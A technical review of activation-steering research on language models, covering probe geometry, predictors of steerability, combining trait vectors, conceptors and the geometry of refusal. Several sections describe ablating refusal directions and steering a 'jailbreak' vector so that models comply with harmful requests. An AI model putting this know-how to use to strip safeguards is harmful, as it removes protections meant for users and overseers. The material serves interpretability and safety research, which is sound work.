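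Their theorem considers all activations to which the probe gives a chosen score. If one of these changes the model's predictions least, dual steering leads to it. The theorem measures the change by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Under two further assumptions, the same activation also changes the off-target predictions least:

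- The probe's score determines the probability of the concept exactly, at every activation.
- The concept varies separately from everything else, so that, for instance, the odds of "mother" against "father" equal the odds of "aunt" against "uncle".

The first assumption rules out contamination. If the probe also responds to B, dual steering has no way to protect B.

The researchers tested the method on Gemma-3-4B, a language model, and MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images. They used mean differences as probes and steered until the target concept had a probability of 0.9999. Both plain addition and dual steering reached that target, but plain addition disturbed the off-target predictions more on all three measures. In one example, they tried to change the next verb to the third person after a prompt ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Dual steering moved probability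 from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while plain addition also promoted "to". In MetaCLIP-2, they steered the caption "a photo of one cat" from cat to dog. Partway through plain addition, the best match was a picture of a cat and a dog together.

Plain addition worked better when the vector was the mean difference in activations, which is already a displacement. For several concepts, this kept the overall divergence low, although the ranking of the other outputs could still shift. The theorem's first assumption also failed in practice, because at the same probe score the concept was usually less likely after dual steering than in natural text.

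The theory applies directly only to representations that feed a softmax. People often steer in the middle layers, where many non-linear steps separate the activation from the output. Park, Nief and colleagues leave those layers to future work.

### A separate geometry for each input

Gao and colleagues offer a rival account meant to cover the middle layers. Their cylindrical representation hypothesis keeps fixed concept directions but drops orthogonality, and describes a different geometry around each input.

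The cylinder's central axis is the change v that would turn the representation of one input's output into that of a fluent output expressing the target concept. This change is a sum of contributions from many concepts, and each contribution has a part along v and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts must cancel, because the contributions add up to v. For instance, if v = a + 0.5b = (1.3, 0.4), the perpendicular part of a is about (0.09, −0.28) and that of 0.5b is about (−0.09, 0.28).

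A steering vector is an average over other inputs, so it rarely points along a new input's axis and usually has a sideways component. Gao and colleagues describe this component as a position in a plane perpendicular to the axis. In some sectors of the plane it promotes the target concept, which then appears at low steering strength, while in others it promotes competing concepts that delay or suppress the target. The same vector can therefore succeed on one input and fail on another.

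They prove that v and the steering vector determine the size of the sideways push but not whether it helps. When there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts add up to the same v, and the favourable sectors depend on the mixture.

They tested these ideas on 100 concepts in chat versions of Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B, and repeated the tests on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. To estimate v, they compared activations with and without an instruction to express the concept. When they shrank the sideways part of the steering vector, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text stayed coherent for longer. The sideways part therefore helps the concept appear but also makes the text less coherent. Another test compared pairs of inputs with similar v. If v determined the favourable sectors, such inputs should respond at similar strengths, but the correlation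 was −0.034. This null result fits the hypothesis, but it also fits any other explanation in which something besides v matters.

They also mapped the geometry around individual inputs by optimising vectors of 20 different lengths to produce the target text. Three directions accounted for 95% of the variance among these vectors. This is weaker evidence for a cylinder than it sounds, because every optimisation started from a multiple of v. The average loss (the quantity they minimised) changed by 6.05 along the axis and by 0.51 across directions within the plane. With random directions, the change within the plane was only 0.07. The sectors therefore seem to be real, but on average they mattered much less than position along the axis.

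### What predicts unreliable steering

Some behaviours are consistently easier to steer than others, even if the effect of steering on a single input is hard to predict. Braun computed mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters and tested each on 500 questions. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

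Steering worked best for behaviours whose training pairs agreed on a direction. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair i, let s be the average of these differences, which is the steering vector, and let θᵢ be the angle between Δᵢ and s. Since s·s is the average of Δᵢ·s, dividing by the length of s gives

|s| = average of |Δᵢ| cos θᵢ

Differences that point in many directions cancel, which makes s short. In Braun's data, the individual differences were about twice as long as s for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If the differences have similar lengths, these ratios correspond to average cosines with s of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Relative to their average length, the differences varied in length by a similar amount for easy and hard behaviours, so the main problem was variation in direction.

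In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai extended this to six models and 38 datasets. They defined steerability as the rate at which the preference for the intended answer grows with steering strength. Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the difference between the two group means divided by the total variance within the groups. Across all models, its correlation with steerability was 0.76, which fell only to 0.74 after controlling for the dataset or the layer.

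They then used artificial activations with known feature directions to investigate what the predictors detect. They varied how many other features were active and how much the directions could overlap, and measured how closely the mean difference matched the true direction. The first column of figures below comes from the real models and the other three from the artificial data.

| Predictor | Correlation with steerability | With match to true direction | With number of active features | With maximum overlap |
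|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.91 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| Agreement of pairs with the mean difference | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.90 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| Number of dimensions the differences fill | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.42 | 0.37 | −0.12 |

The two best predictors of steerability therefore track how well the concept's direction can be found from the data, and are unrelated to how much the feature directions overlap.

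In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the length of the mean difference between positive and negative examples did not predict steering quality across 50 behaviours. A large mean difference is less informative if the examples also vary widely, and the signal-to-noise ratio corrects for that.

Steering can also fail when the two groups are separable. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found layers of Gemma-2-2B where a trained probe was more than 93% accurate but steering had no effect. His predictor applies the model's output vectors directly to an earlier layer and counts how often the correct word scores highest. In five models, the predictor's best value over all layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect, measured across 24 concepts with one-word answers. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero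 on both measures. Without them, it was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and at least 0.84 in three others.

### Scatter or overlap

On this evidence, scatter among the training differences explains more of the unreliability than overlap between concept directions does. But the two causes are partly connected. If each training pair changes a different mixture of concepts, as Gao and colleagues suppose, that alone makes the differences scatter.

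The artificial data are also limited, because the maximum overlap was never above 0.24 and the other features were equally common in both groups, which rules out systematic contamination. The results on real models are correlations, and one of Braun's experiments suggests that increasing agreement does not by itself improve steering. When he added instructions to the training prompts, the differences agreed much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better, possibly because the instructions added the same irrelevant component to every difference.

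Agreement between training pairs does not show that a steering vector is free of other concepts. If every old person in the pairs is a man and every young person is a woman, all the differences include gender as well as age, so they still agree with each other. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026), random or mislabelled examples did not systematically turn the steering vector away from its true direction, but examples of a different behaviour turned it towards that behaviour. In one case where the two behaviours were correlated, an averaging method designed to resist bad data turned the vector even further.

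These predictors also mostly concern the change in the behaviour that the vector targets, which *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) calls the self-effect. A low-scatter vector can have a strong self-effect and still change other behaviours. Billa's predictor correlated at 0.63 to 0.65 with the ratio of the gain on the target to the change in predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. But this ratio rises with the gain even if the damage stays the same. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), side effects generally grew as methods expressed the target concept more strongly. Once the researchers counted a broad range of side effects, no activation steering method offered a clearly better trade-off than describing the concept in the prompt.

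## Adding several steering vectors at once

To give a model two traits at once, researchers can add one steering vector for each. Suppose that v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and cosine c, and that their strengths are α₁ and α₂. Adding both changes the reading along v₁ by

α₁ + α₂c

With equal strengths, the change in each reading approaches twice its orthogonal value as c approaches 1, and zero as c approaches −1. In the running example c is 0.6, so adding a + b = (1.6, 0.8) raises both readings by 1.6 instead of 1. To raise A while lowering B, we add a − b = (0.4, −0.8), which raises A's reading by only 0.4 and lowers B's by only 0.4.

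The simplest remedy is to rescale the strengths. Multiplying a + b by 0.625 raises both readings by exactly 1, and multiplying a − b by 2.5 changes them by 1 and −1. With more traits, the strengths are found by solving a system of linear equations, with one equation per trait. The corrected vector can be large, since 2.5(a − b) is more than twice as long as a. The correction is also right only if later layers read the concepts along a and b. If they read along p and q, the plain sum already raises each concept by exactly 1. The experiments below don't test this correction.

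### Measured overlaps between traits

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) computed mean-difference vectors for conversational tones in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. At layer 14, "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, and "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46. Random vectors in the model's 3,072 dimensions typically have cosines with a magnitude of about 0.018, roughly 25 times smaller. Among 13 personality traits, most cosines were small, but a few related traits overlapped strongly.

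Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found still larger overlaps in a Llama 2 chat model. The traits they studied include power-seeking, willingness to coordinate with other AIs, and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table shows cosines from both papers and the reading they imply for the first trait when its vector has strength 1.

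| Pair of traits | Cosine | Change if the second vector is added | Change if it is subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination, power-seeking | 0.87 | 1.87 | 0.13 |
| Deception, dishonesty | 0.76 | 1.76 | 0.24 |
| Corrigibility, power-seeking | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Casual, empathetic | 0.46 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| Wealth-seeking, short-sightedness | 0.03 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Concise, expert | −0.45 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
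| Honesty, dishonesty | −0.52 | 0.48 | 1.52 |

Some of these overlaps probably come from the data. The vectors for power-seeking and for accepting correction point in similar directions, even though one would expect a power-seeking AI to resist correction. This could happen, for instance, if the answers that match each behavior tend to begin with "Yes" in both datasets.

Vectors also differ in length. At layer 7 of the 3-billion-parameter model, the longest trait vector that Ghasemi and colleagues compared was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. A plain sum would therefore give more weight to traits with longer vectors, even if all the vectors were orthogonal.

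### Vectors that compose fairly well

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) combined steering vectors for three largely unrelated attributes, namely the language of the answer, compliance with harmful requests (jailbreak) and conciseness. In four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the cosines between these vectors stayed close to zero at all depths. The main exception was a slight positive overlap between language and conciseness in late layers.

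The researchers added each vector at a layer and strength that had worked well for it alone. They scored the results with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one attribute fails, and compared them with the results of putting instructions in the prompt. On average, adding vectors scored higher than prompting in all four models, both for language plus jailbreak and for all three attributes together. For language plus conciseness, it generally scored lower.

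This pattern fits their conjecture that vectors compose well when they are orthogonal, but the models' safety training could also explain it. The jailbreak prompts asked the models to do things they were trained to refuse, and they often refused. Prompting worked better for a short answer in German, which nothing in their training discourages. The cosines are also an imperfect guide to this experiment because the language vector was added at an earlier layer (layer 6 in the 8-billion-parameter model) than the other two (layer 14), and the layers in between could have changed its effect.

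### Penalising overlap during training

Instead of accepting the vectors that mean differences provide, one can train vectors to overlap less. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, do this in a method called MAT-Steer. It learns one vector θ for each attribute, along with a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the vector acts on each token. Training moves the activations of undesirable answers towards those of desirable ones. It also penalises

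the sum of cos²(θᵢ, θⱼ) over all pairs of vectors

Other penalties keep the gates closed where an activation already has the desired attribute and limit how many vectors act on one token. After steering, the method restores the activation's original length. The penalty on overlap is soft because related attributes may need to share some direction, which a strict rule would forbid.

In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, MAT-Steer raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, from 49.9% to 61.9%. Putting examples in the prompt instead raised it to 55.3%. MAT-Steer also beat prompting on tests of toxicity and bias. The other remedies below were not compared with prompting.

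Removing the penalty on overlap lowered the TruthfulQA score to 59.7%, so that penalty accounts for about 2 of the 12 points gained. Removing either of the penalties on the gates lowered the score more, to 57.4% or 58.1%. On toxic text, the gate for the toxicity vector averaged 0.61 and the gates for the other attributes averaged 0.14. Vectors that rarely act strongly on the same token have little chance to interfere with each other, regardless of the angle between them.

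### What orthogonalization discards

The standard way to make existing vectors orthogonal is the Gram–Schmidt procedure. It keeps the first vector and subtracts from each later one its components along those before it. Orthogonalizing b against a gives

b − a(a·b) = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6(1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

This vector, b − 0.6a, no longer points along b, and its cosine with b is 0.8. Adding it raises the amount of B by 1 and lowers the amount of A by 0.6. The reading along a stays the same only because the drop in A cancels what b adds to that reading.

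The result also depends on the order of orthogonalization. Starting from b leaves b intact and turns a into (0.64, −0.48), so the sum is (1.24, 0.32) instead of (1, 0.8). The geometry doesn't determine which trait should come first.

When two traits overlap as much as coordination and power-seeking, making the second vector orthogonal to the first leaves it with only about a quarter of its squared length. If the discarded part came from contamination, removing it improves the vector. But if the traits are related in meaning, the shared part may produce much of either vector's effect. The same question arises when researchers remove a refusal component from a steering vector.

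Orthogonalising the vectors symmetrically makes the result independent of their order and spreads the distortion between them. The closest pair of orthogonal unit vectors to a and b has a cosine of 0.95 with each original, whereas Gram–Schmidt leaves one vector unchanged and gives the other a cosine of 0.8 with its original. *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* (2026) compares Gram–Schmidt with an optimisation procedure on text embeddings of news narratives, some pairs of which have cosines above 0.9. Gram–Schmidt distorted the embeddings so badly that they no longer represented the narratives, and the optimised vectors did better.

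### Setting amounts instead of adding

Ogasawara and colleagues keep the steering vectors as they are and change the coordinates instead. Their method splits an activation into a part within the space spanned by the steering vectors and a remainder, which it leaves unchanged. It writes the first part as a weighted sum of the steering vectors and treats each coefficient as the amount of one trait. In the running example, these amounts are x and y in h = xa + yb, which the probes p and q recover. The method rescales the amounts so that −1 and 1 match the average negative and positive examples, sets them to the desired values and converts back.

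The change of coordinates matters only because the method sets the coefficients rather than adding to them. Adding to each coefficient and converting back gives h + α₁a + α₂b, which is ordinary addition. In one test, Ogasawara and colleagues still report different results for addition with and without the change of coordinates, so the difference must come from something else, such as the strengths used.

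Without the map, the result of setting readings one at a time depends on the order, as it does with Gram–Schmidt. If we start from zero and set the reading along a to 1, then the reading along b to 1, the second step raises the reading along a to 1.24. In the opposite order, the reading along b ends at 1.24. With the map, setting one amount doesn't change the other, so the order doesn't matter.

The main test measured how far the researchers could move one trait while holding a second at its negative or positive setting. The first two columns use the model's preference between two fixed answers, averaged over ten pairs of overlapping traits. The last two use another model's 0-to-10 ratings of written answers, averaged over six pairs.

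| Method | Fixed answers, second trait at −1 | Fixed answers, second trait at +1 | Written answers, second trait at −1 | Written answers, second trait at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.55 | 1.79 | 1.95 | 2.79 |
| Setting without the map | 3.22 | 3.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Setting with the map | 3.22 | 3.51 | 2.24 | 3.29 |

On fixed answers, setting the traits brings nearly all of the gain, and orthogonalization adds little. In written answers, setting the traits without orthogonalization hardly works, and setting them with it is only somewhat better than addition. Because the middle row's results differ so much between the two measures, neither measure is enough to determine how much orthogonalization helps.

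The map also did not make the traits independent. When the researchers varied the second trait's strength, the first trait's score had a standard deviation of 1.51 with addition and 0.83 with the map. When the traits were set in sequence without the map, the standard deviation was 0.98 for a trait set first and 0.36 for a trait set last, which is lower on average than with the map. For wealth-seeking and short-sightedness, the map lowered the standard deviation from 0.57 to 0.22, but their vectors barely overlap, so correcting for overlap cannot explain that improvement.

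Further tests gave mixed results. In Qwen3-8B, setting with the map gave a wider range than addition when the second trait was at −1 (0.69 against 0.54) but a narrower one at +1 (0.38 against 0.62). On the three datasets used to test MAT-Steer, the map lowered accuracy compared with setting alone, from 84.0% to 78.5% on TruthfulQA and by less on the other two. With or without the map, setting scored well above addition, which reached 54.0% on TruthfulQA even after the researchers had rescaled each vector to its most effective range.

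Some interference between traits may remain after orthogonalization, as with warmth and sycophancy. Steering against sycophancy alone lowered a model's warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding the warmth vector raised it to 30.0, and setting both traits with the map raised it to 43.0, still far below the original. The researchers had tried to separate the two traits by writing warm and cold answers with the same factual content and degree of agreement, but they suspect that some of their examples still express both.

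### One rotation for all traits

ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, rotates activations within one subspace that contains all the chosen traits. For each trait, it takes the mean difference and the main remaining direction in which the training pairs vary. It then finds an orthonormal basis for the span of these vectors. At each token, a gate for each trait opens in proportion to how far the activation points against that trait. The gate-weighted sum of the trait vectors gives a target direction. ORBIT rotates the part of the activation inside the subspace to that direction, keeping its length the same, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

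An orthonormal basis for the subspace does not make the trait vectors orthogonal. If an activation's reading is negative only along "concise", the target is the "concise" vector, and turning the activation fully towards it makes the reading along "expert" negative. The gate for "expert" can then open at a later layer. ORBIT thus handles conflicts between traits as they arise but does not remove the overlap between their vectors.

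The researchers compared ORBIT with plain addition in three models, using another model's ratings from 0 to 10. They set the strength of addition for each combination of traits at the largest value that kept the text coherent. This controls the total push but does not use the cosines to divide it among the traits. Averaged over the models, ORBIT's lead was:

| Attributes | One at a time | Two together | Three together |
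|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational tones | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Personality traits | 0.87 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

Better handling of overlap explains at most part of this lead. ORBIT was already ahead with a single personality trait, when there was no second vector to interfere. Its lead was also much smaller for the tones, which include the strongly overlapping pairs, than for the personality traits, most of which overlap little.

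An optional step in ORBIT may be more useful than the rotation it follows. This step adds each trait's mean difference, scaled by the gate so that vectors are added only where an activation lacks the trait. For pairs of personality traits in a Qwen model, the average rating was 2.13 with no steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with both rotation and the gated addition at its standard size. Ordinary addition at the same multiplier scored 2.02 and made much of the text incoherent.

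Ghasemi and colleagues also tried applying a separate rotation for each trait, one after the other. With empathy and sycophancy, the empathy rating was 6.75 in one order and 7.31 in the other, while the sycophancy rating stayed near its original 1.94 in both. ORBIT raised the empathy rating to 8.75 and the sycophancy rating to 3.44.

### Replacing vectors with soft subspaces

A conceptor replaces the steering vector with a matrix. If R is the average of hhᵀ over activations that express a concept, the conceptor is

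C = R(R + tI)⁻¹

where t is a positive number. Steering multiplies the activation by C, usually with an overall scale factor. A direction in which the examples have average squared size s gets multiplied by s/(s + t). An ordinary projection keeps or deletes a direction completely, whereas a conceptor keeps strong directions almost whole and shrinks weak ones.

Two conceptors can be combined with an AND operation, (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹. If both multiply a direction by 0.9, the combination multiplies it by 0.82. If one multiplies it by 0.9 and the other by 0.1, the result is about 0.10. AND therefore keeps what two concepts share, which is the part that Gram–Schmidt removes from the second vector. It works only when the concepts overlap, although overlap makes addition more complicated. The NOT operation, I − C, suppresses the directions a concept uses.

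Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, tested the AND operation on three combined tasks, such as translating a word into French and giving its antonym. In GPT-J, combining conceptors with AND beat averaging the two steering vectors on all three. But conceptors were already better on single tasks, with 52% accuracy on antonyms against 21% for addition and 31% for an improved version of addition. Their advantage on combined tasks may therefore have little to do with how they were combined.

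Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, studied how the result depends on overlap. They compared the ten main directions of each concept on a scale from 0 (orthogonal subspaces) to 1 (identical subspaces). Political leaning and sentiment scored about 0.19, and attitudes to abortion and to LGBTQ rights about 0.50. Random subspaces of this size in Gemma-2-2B would score about 0.004, so even political leaning and sentiment are far from orthogonal by that standard. Some of the overlap may be trivial, because they did not subtract the average activation, and a single direction common to all text would add 0.1 to the score.

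Gemma-2-2B answered 300 questions for each pair of concepts, choosing among answers that matched both concepts, only one or neither. Combining the conceptors for abortion and LGBTQ rights with AND raised the probability of the answer matching both from 0.29 to 0.34. Combining the abortion conceptor with the negation (NOT) of the LGBTQ rights conceptor raised the probability of the abortion-only answer from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the LGBTQ-only answer from 0.31 to 0.22. For politics and sentiment, AND raised the probability of the answer matching both from 0.26 to 0.32, but the model did not choose that answer more often.

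These are modest shifts from the best settings found for each method, and the test did not include added steering vectors. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared conceptors with addition only for single concepts, where addition more often produced repetitive or incoherent text. Conceptors can select what two concepts share, but they have not been tested against well-scaled addition for combining traits in current chat models.

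## Why orthogonal directions can still affect each other

If two directions are orthogonal, ablating one leaves the activation's component along the other unchanged at that layer, but not necessarily at later layers. Suppose an activation has coordinates h₁ and h₂ along two orthogonal directions, and the next layer adds max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1) to h₂. If the activation is (1, 1), the layer adds 1 and h₂ becomes 2. If we first ablate h₁, the activation is (0, 1), the layer adds nothing, and h₂ stays at 1, half its value without the ablation.

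### How later layers connect two directions

Even a linear layer can connect orthogonal directions, for instance by adding half of h₁ to h₂. That connection is the same for every activation, so anyone who knew the layer's weights could compensate with one fixed correction. In the first example, however, the effect depends on the rest of the activation. Ablating h₁ lowers the later value of h₂ by 1 if the activation is (1, 1) but does not change it if the activation is (1, 0), so no fixed correction works for both.

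Normalisation also connects orthogonal directions. Before each processing step, a transformer rescales the activation, typically by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. This leaves (1, 1) unchanged but turns (0, 1) into (0, 1.41). Ablating h₁ therefore increases the h₂ that the next step receives. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports this effect in real models. The researchers ablated an attention head and held all later components at their original outputs, except for the normalisation factor. The change in that factor alone restored a significant part of the model's lost preference for the correct next word.

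Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyzes a single block in which an attention head writes to the residual stream before an MLP (a small network that processes each token separately) reads it. According to the derivation, ablating the head also changes the MLP's output, by an amount roughly proportional to what the head had written. Ablating the MLP does not affect the head, which has already run. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, predictions that ignored this interaction were worse where it was larger (rank correlation −0.83 over 39 ablations).

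Later layers can also compensate for an ablation, as they did in the Chinchilla 7B model when researchers ablated an earlier layer (the "Hydra effect"). *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews this and other research on self-repair. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found refusal features that stay inactive until other features are suppressed. So ablating one direction can strengthen an orthogonal one as well as weaken it.

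### Two orthogonal refusal directions

The main evidence that orthogonal directions interact in chat models comes from *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues. They took the usual mean-difference refusal direction v and searched for a second direction r, with r·v = 0, that also influences refusal. On 128 harmful requests, they measured the cosine between the last token's activation and each direction at every layer, first without intervention and then while ablating the other direction. Ablating r weakened the expression of v in later layers, and ablating v weakened the expression of r.

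The ablation could not have caused these drops directly, because removing a component orthogonal to v shortens the activation and so increases its cosine with v. The ablation must have changed the output of the layers in between, so that they wrote less along v or more in other directions.

However, this pair is atypical. The researchers chose both directions for their influence on refusal, so both probably feed into the same later computation. The experiment shows that orthogonal directions can interact, but not how often they do.

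*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, tests whether applying two directions at layers 5 and 10 gives the same result in either order. The results of the two orders differed by 0.719 on average for the study's chosen pair and by 0.915 for 100 random pairs. The study treats the smaller difference as a sign of independence, but about 8 of the random pairs had an even smaller one. Reversing the order also changes the layer at which each direction acts, so the results could differ even if the directions never interacted.

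### Damage to truthfulness

Ablating a refusal direction can also harm abilities that have no obvious connection to refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the mean difference lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8. Wollschläger and colleagues also optimised a refusal direction with a penalty on changes to the model's answers to harmless requests. They did not require this direction to be orthogonal to the mean difference. Ablating the optimised direction lowered the score only to 51.4.

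Choosing a different direction therefore avoided 3.6 of the 8 points lost, much as LEACE avoids part of the damage from orthogonal projection. Across seven models, the loss ranged from 3.0 to 8.3 points with the mean difference and from 1.8 to 4.4 with the optimised direction. The optimised direction reduced the loss by 40% on average, but the reduction ranged from 10% in one Qwen model to 61% in another. The remaining loss may occur because other abilities share later computations with refusal, or because the optimised direction is still not the best one. The scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

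### Representational independence

Because orthogonality was not enough, Wollschläger and colleagues defined a condition that covers later layers too. Let h be the activation at some layer in a normal run. Let h[u] and h[v] be the activations at the same layer when u or v, respectively, is ablated throughout the model. The directions u and v are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every one of them,

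cos(h, v) = cos(h[u], v) and cos(h, u) = cos(h[v], u)

Ablating either direction must therefore leave the expression of the other unchanged, whether any effect would be linear, non-linear or built up over many layers.

To find such directions, they penalized changes in these cosines during their search. In Gemma 2 2B, this produced a direction that influenced refusal, although it and the mean difference barely affected each other's expression. They then repeated the search several times, requiring each new direction to be independent of all the earlier ones. In every model tested, they found several directions whose ablation affected refusal significantly more than ablating random vectors did.

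This is good evidence that refusal does not depend on a single direction. If it did, a direction that leaves the expression of the mean difference intact should have little influence on refusal. Ablating several independent directions together also had a larger effect than ablating one, while ablating mean differences from several layers together brought no improvement. However, mean differences from different layers of one model probably overlap heavily, which makes this comparison less informative.

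The number of independent directions is much less certain. Each new direction influenced refusal less than the ones before it, which may be because models contain only a few or because the search became harder as the constraints accumulated. The researchers also optimised every direction towards the same example responses, which they acknowledge may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

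### Concept cones

The same study describes whole regions of refusal directions, called concept cones. Given orthogonal vectors b₁, …, b_N of length 1, the cone contains every non-zero combination

x₁b₁ + … + x_N b_N, with all xᵢ ≥ 0

In two dimensions, such a cone is a quarter of the plane. In all the models tested, the search found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction influences refusal. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models had cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their longer activation vectors leave more room for distinct directions.

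A five-dimensional cone can come from a single mechanism. The search forces the vectors bᵢ to be orthogonal, so their orthogonality is not evidence about the model. Suppose that one direction r controls refusal, and that r = (b₁ + … + b₅)/√5. Each bᵢ then has a cosine of 0.45 with r, so adding any of them, or any mixture in the cone, raises the activation's component along r.

Ablation is harder for this single-direction explanation to account for. If an activation points along r, projecting out b₁ reduces its component along r by only a fifth. The explanation would work only if such a small reduction were enough to change the model's decision. The weakest directions did lose much of their effect as cones gained dimensions, which would be expected if some directions were only partly aligned with a shared one.

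In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks that the model cannot perform. Most cosines between these directions in Gemma 2 9B were between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were close to orthogonal. Yet steering along any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, with almost the same trade-off between the two. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, for example from a moral objection to a statement that the model is not human.

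The ablation results fit less well with the idea that a single direction controls refusal. When Joad and colleagues ablated the direction for harmful requests, refusals of those requests collapsed, but the model still refused about 30–50% of incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found that the different kinds of refusal shared a core set of features and that each also had some of its own, which may explain the remaining refusals.

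Different steering directions can produce the same behaviour. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into the resulting change in the output scores. If Jn = 0, then adding v + n has the same effect as adding v, to a first approximation, because J(v + n) = Jv. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this argument to show that behaviour alone cannot identify a unique steering vector. They also compared mean-difference vectors with vectors along which activations varied most. The two had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32 but produced similar scores for traits such as politeness. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

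### Safety training and the number of refusal dimensions

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined what safety training changes in a model, whereas the studies above search for directions in a finished one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to refuse jailbreaks, then fitted a linear map, Wh + b, to predict its activations after training from its activations h before training. The singular vectors of W − I are mutually orthogonal directions, ordered by how strongly training changed the activations along them. With supervised training, one direction accounted for most of the change in each of the first ten layers. The number of directions needed to account for most of the change peaked around layer 20.

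In later layers, the dominant direction predicted refusal well, while several smaller ones responded to features other than harm, such as fictional framing or role-play. Pan and colleagues traced how directions in layer 14 contributed to the dominant direction in layer 25. The relevance scores were 0.52 for layer 14's dominant direction, −0.11 for the fictional framing direction, and 0.09 for a direction that responded to mentions of ChatGPT. So directions that were orthogonal within layer 14 strengthened or weakened the same direction in layer 25.

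An intervention supported this. When the researchers suppressed most of the smaller directions and left the dominant direction alone, the activations still shifted along the dominant direction and the model refused less often. The activations moved away from the values typical of harmless requests, so the drop in refusals was not caused by harmful requests coming to look harmless. The smaller directions seem to influence refusal in a more complicated way than by raising or lowering one harmfulness score.

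The wording of refusals in the training data also appears to affect how many dimensions refusal occupies. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters. For each harmful request he took the activation minus the average activation on harmless requests, and arranged the results as the rows of a matrix. Its stable rank is

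(sum of all squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

This quantity is 3 if the rows spread equally over three orthogonal directions and close to 1 if one direction dominates. The measured values were about 1 to 3. Since the average row is the refusal direction itself, a low value means that this direction is large compared with the variation around it. The other directions can still have an influence when the value is low.

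Labunets attributes the low values partly to repetitive training examples. Training a model to begin its answer with a particular token pushes the last-layer activation towards that token's output vector. If every refusal begins with "I'm sorry", every example pushes the activation in the same direction. For a matrix that records only the first token of each refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals begin with the same token and 16 if they are split equally among 16 different first tokens.

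To test the explanation, he trained versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with between 1 and 16 different first tokens. He compared the versions when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Using more first tokens raised the stable rank in the middle and later layers, and ablating the mean difference then removed fewer refusals.

This suggests that the concentration of refusal in one direction depends partly on how developers phrase refusals and is not a fixed property of how models represent harm. The evidence comes from one small model, and the test removed only a single direction. Labunets does not expect varied refusals to be a complete defence. A higher stable rank also does not show that the additional directions are independent, since they may still feed the same later computation.

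### Cosine as a proxy for causal independence

Representational independence relies on cosines between activations and directions, which can mislead. In the example at the start of this section, ablating h₁ leaves h₂ at 1 in the first layer but raises the activation's cosine with the second axis from 0.71 to 1. Two directions can therefore fail the definition even if they do not interact. One layer later, the ablation halves h₂ from 2 to 1, yet the cosine rises from 0.89 to 1.

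This problem is usually smaller in real models, where one direction makes up little of an activation's length. If an activation has a cosine of 0.2 with the ablated direction, ablation raises its cosines with orthogonal directions by only 2%. One reason to prefer cosines to raw readings is that a layer that normalises its input responds to relative sizes.

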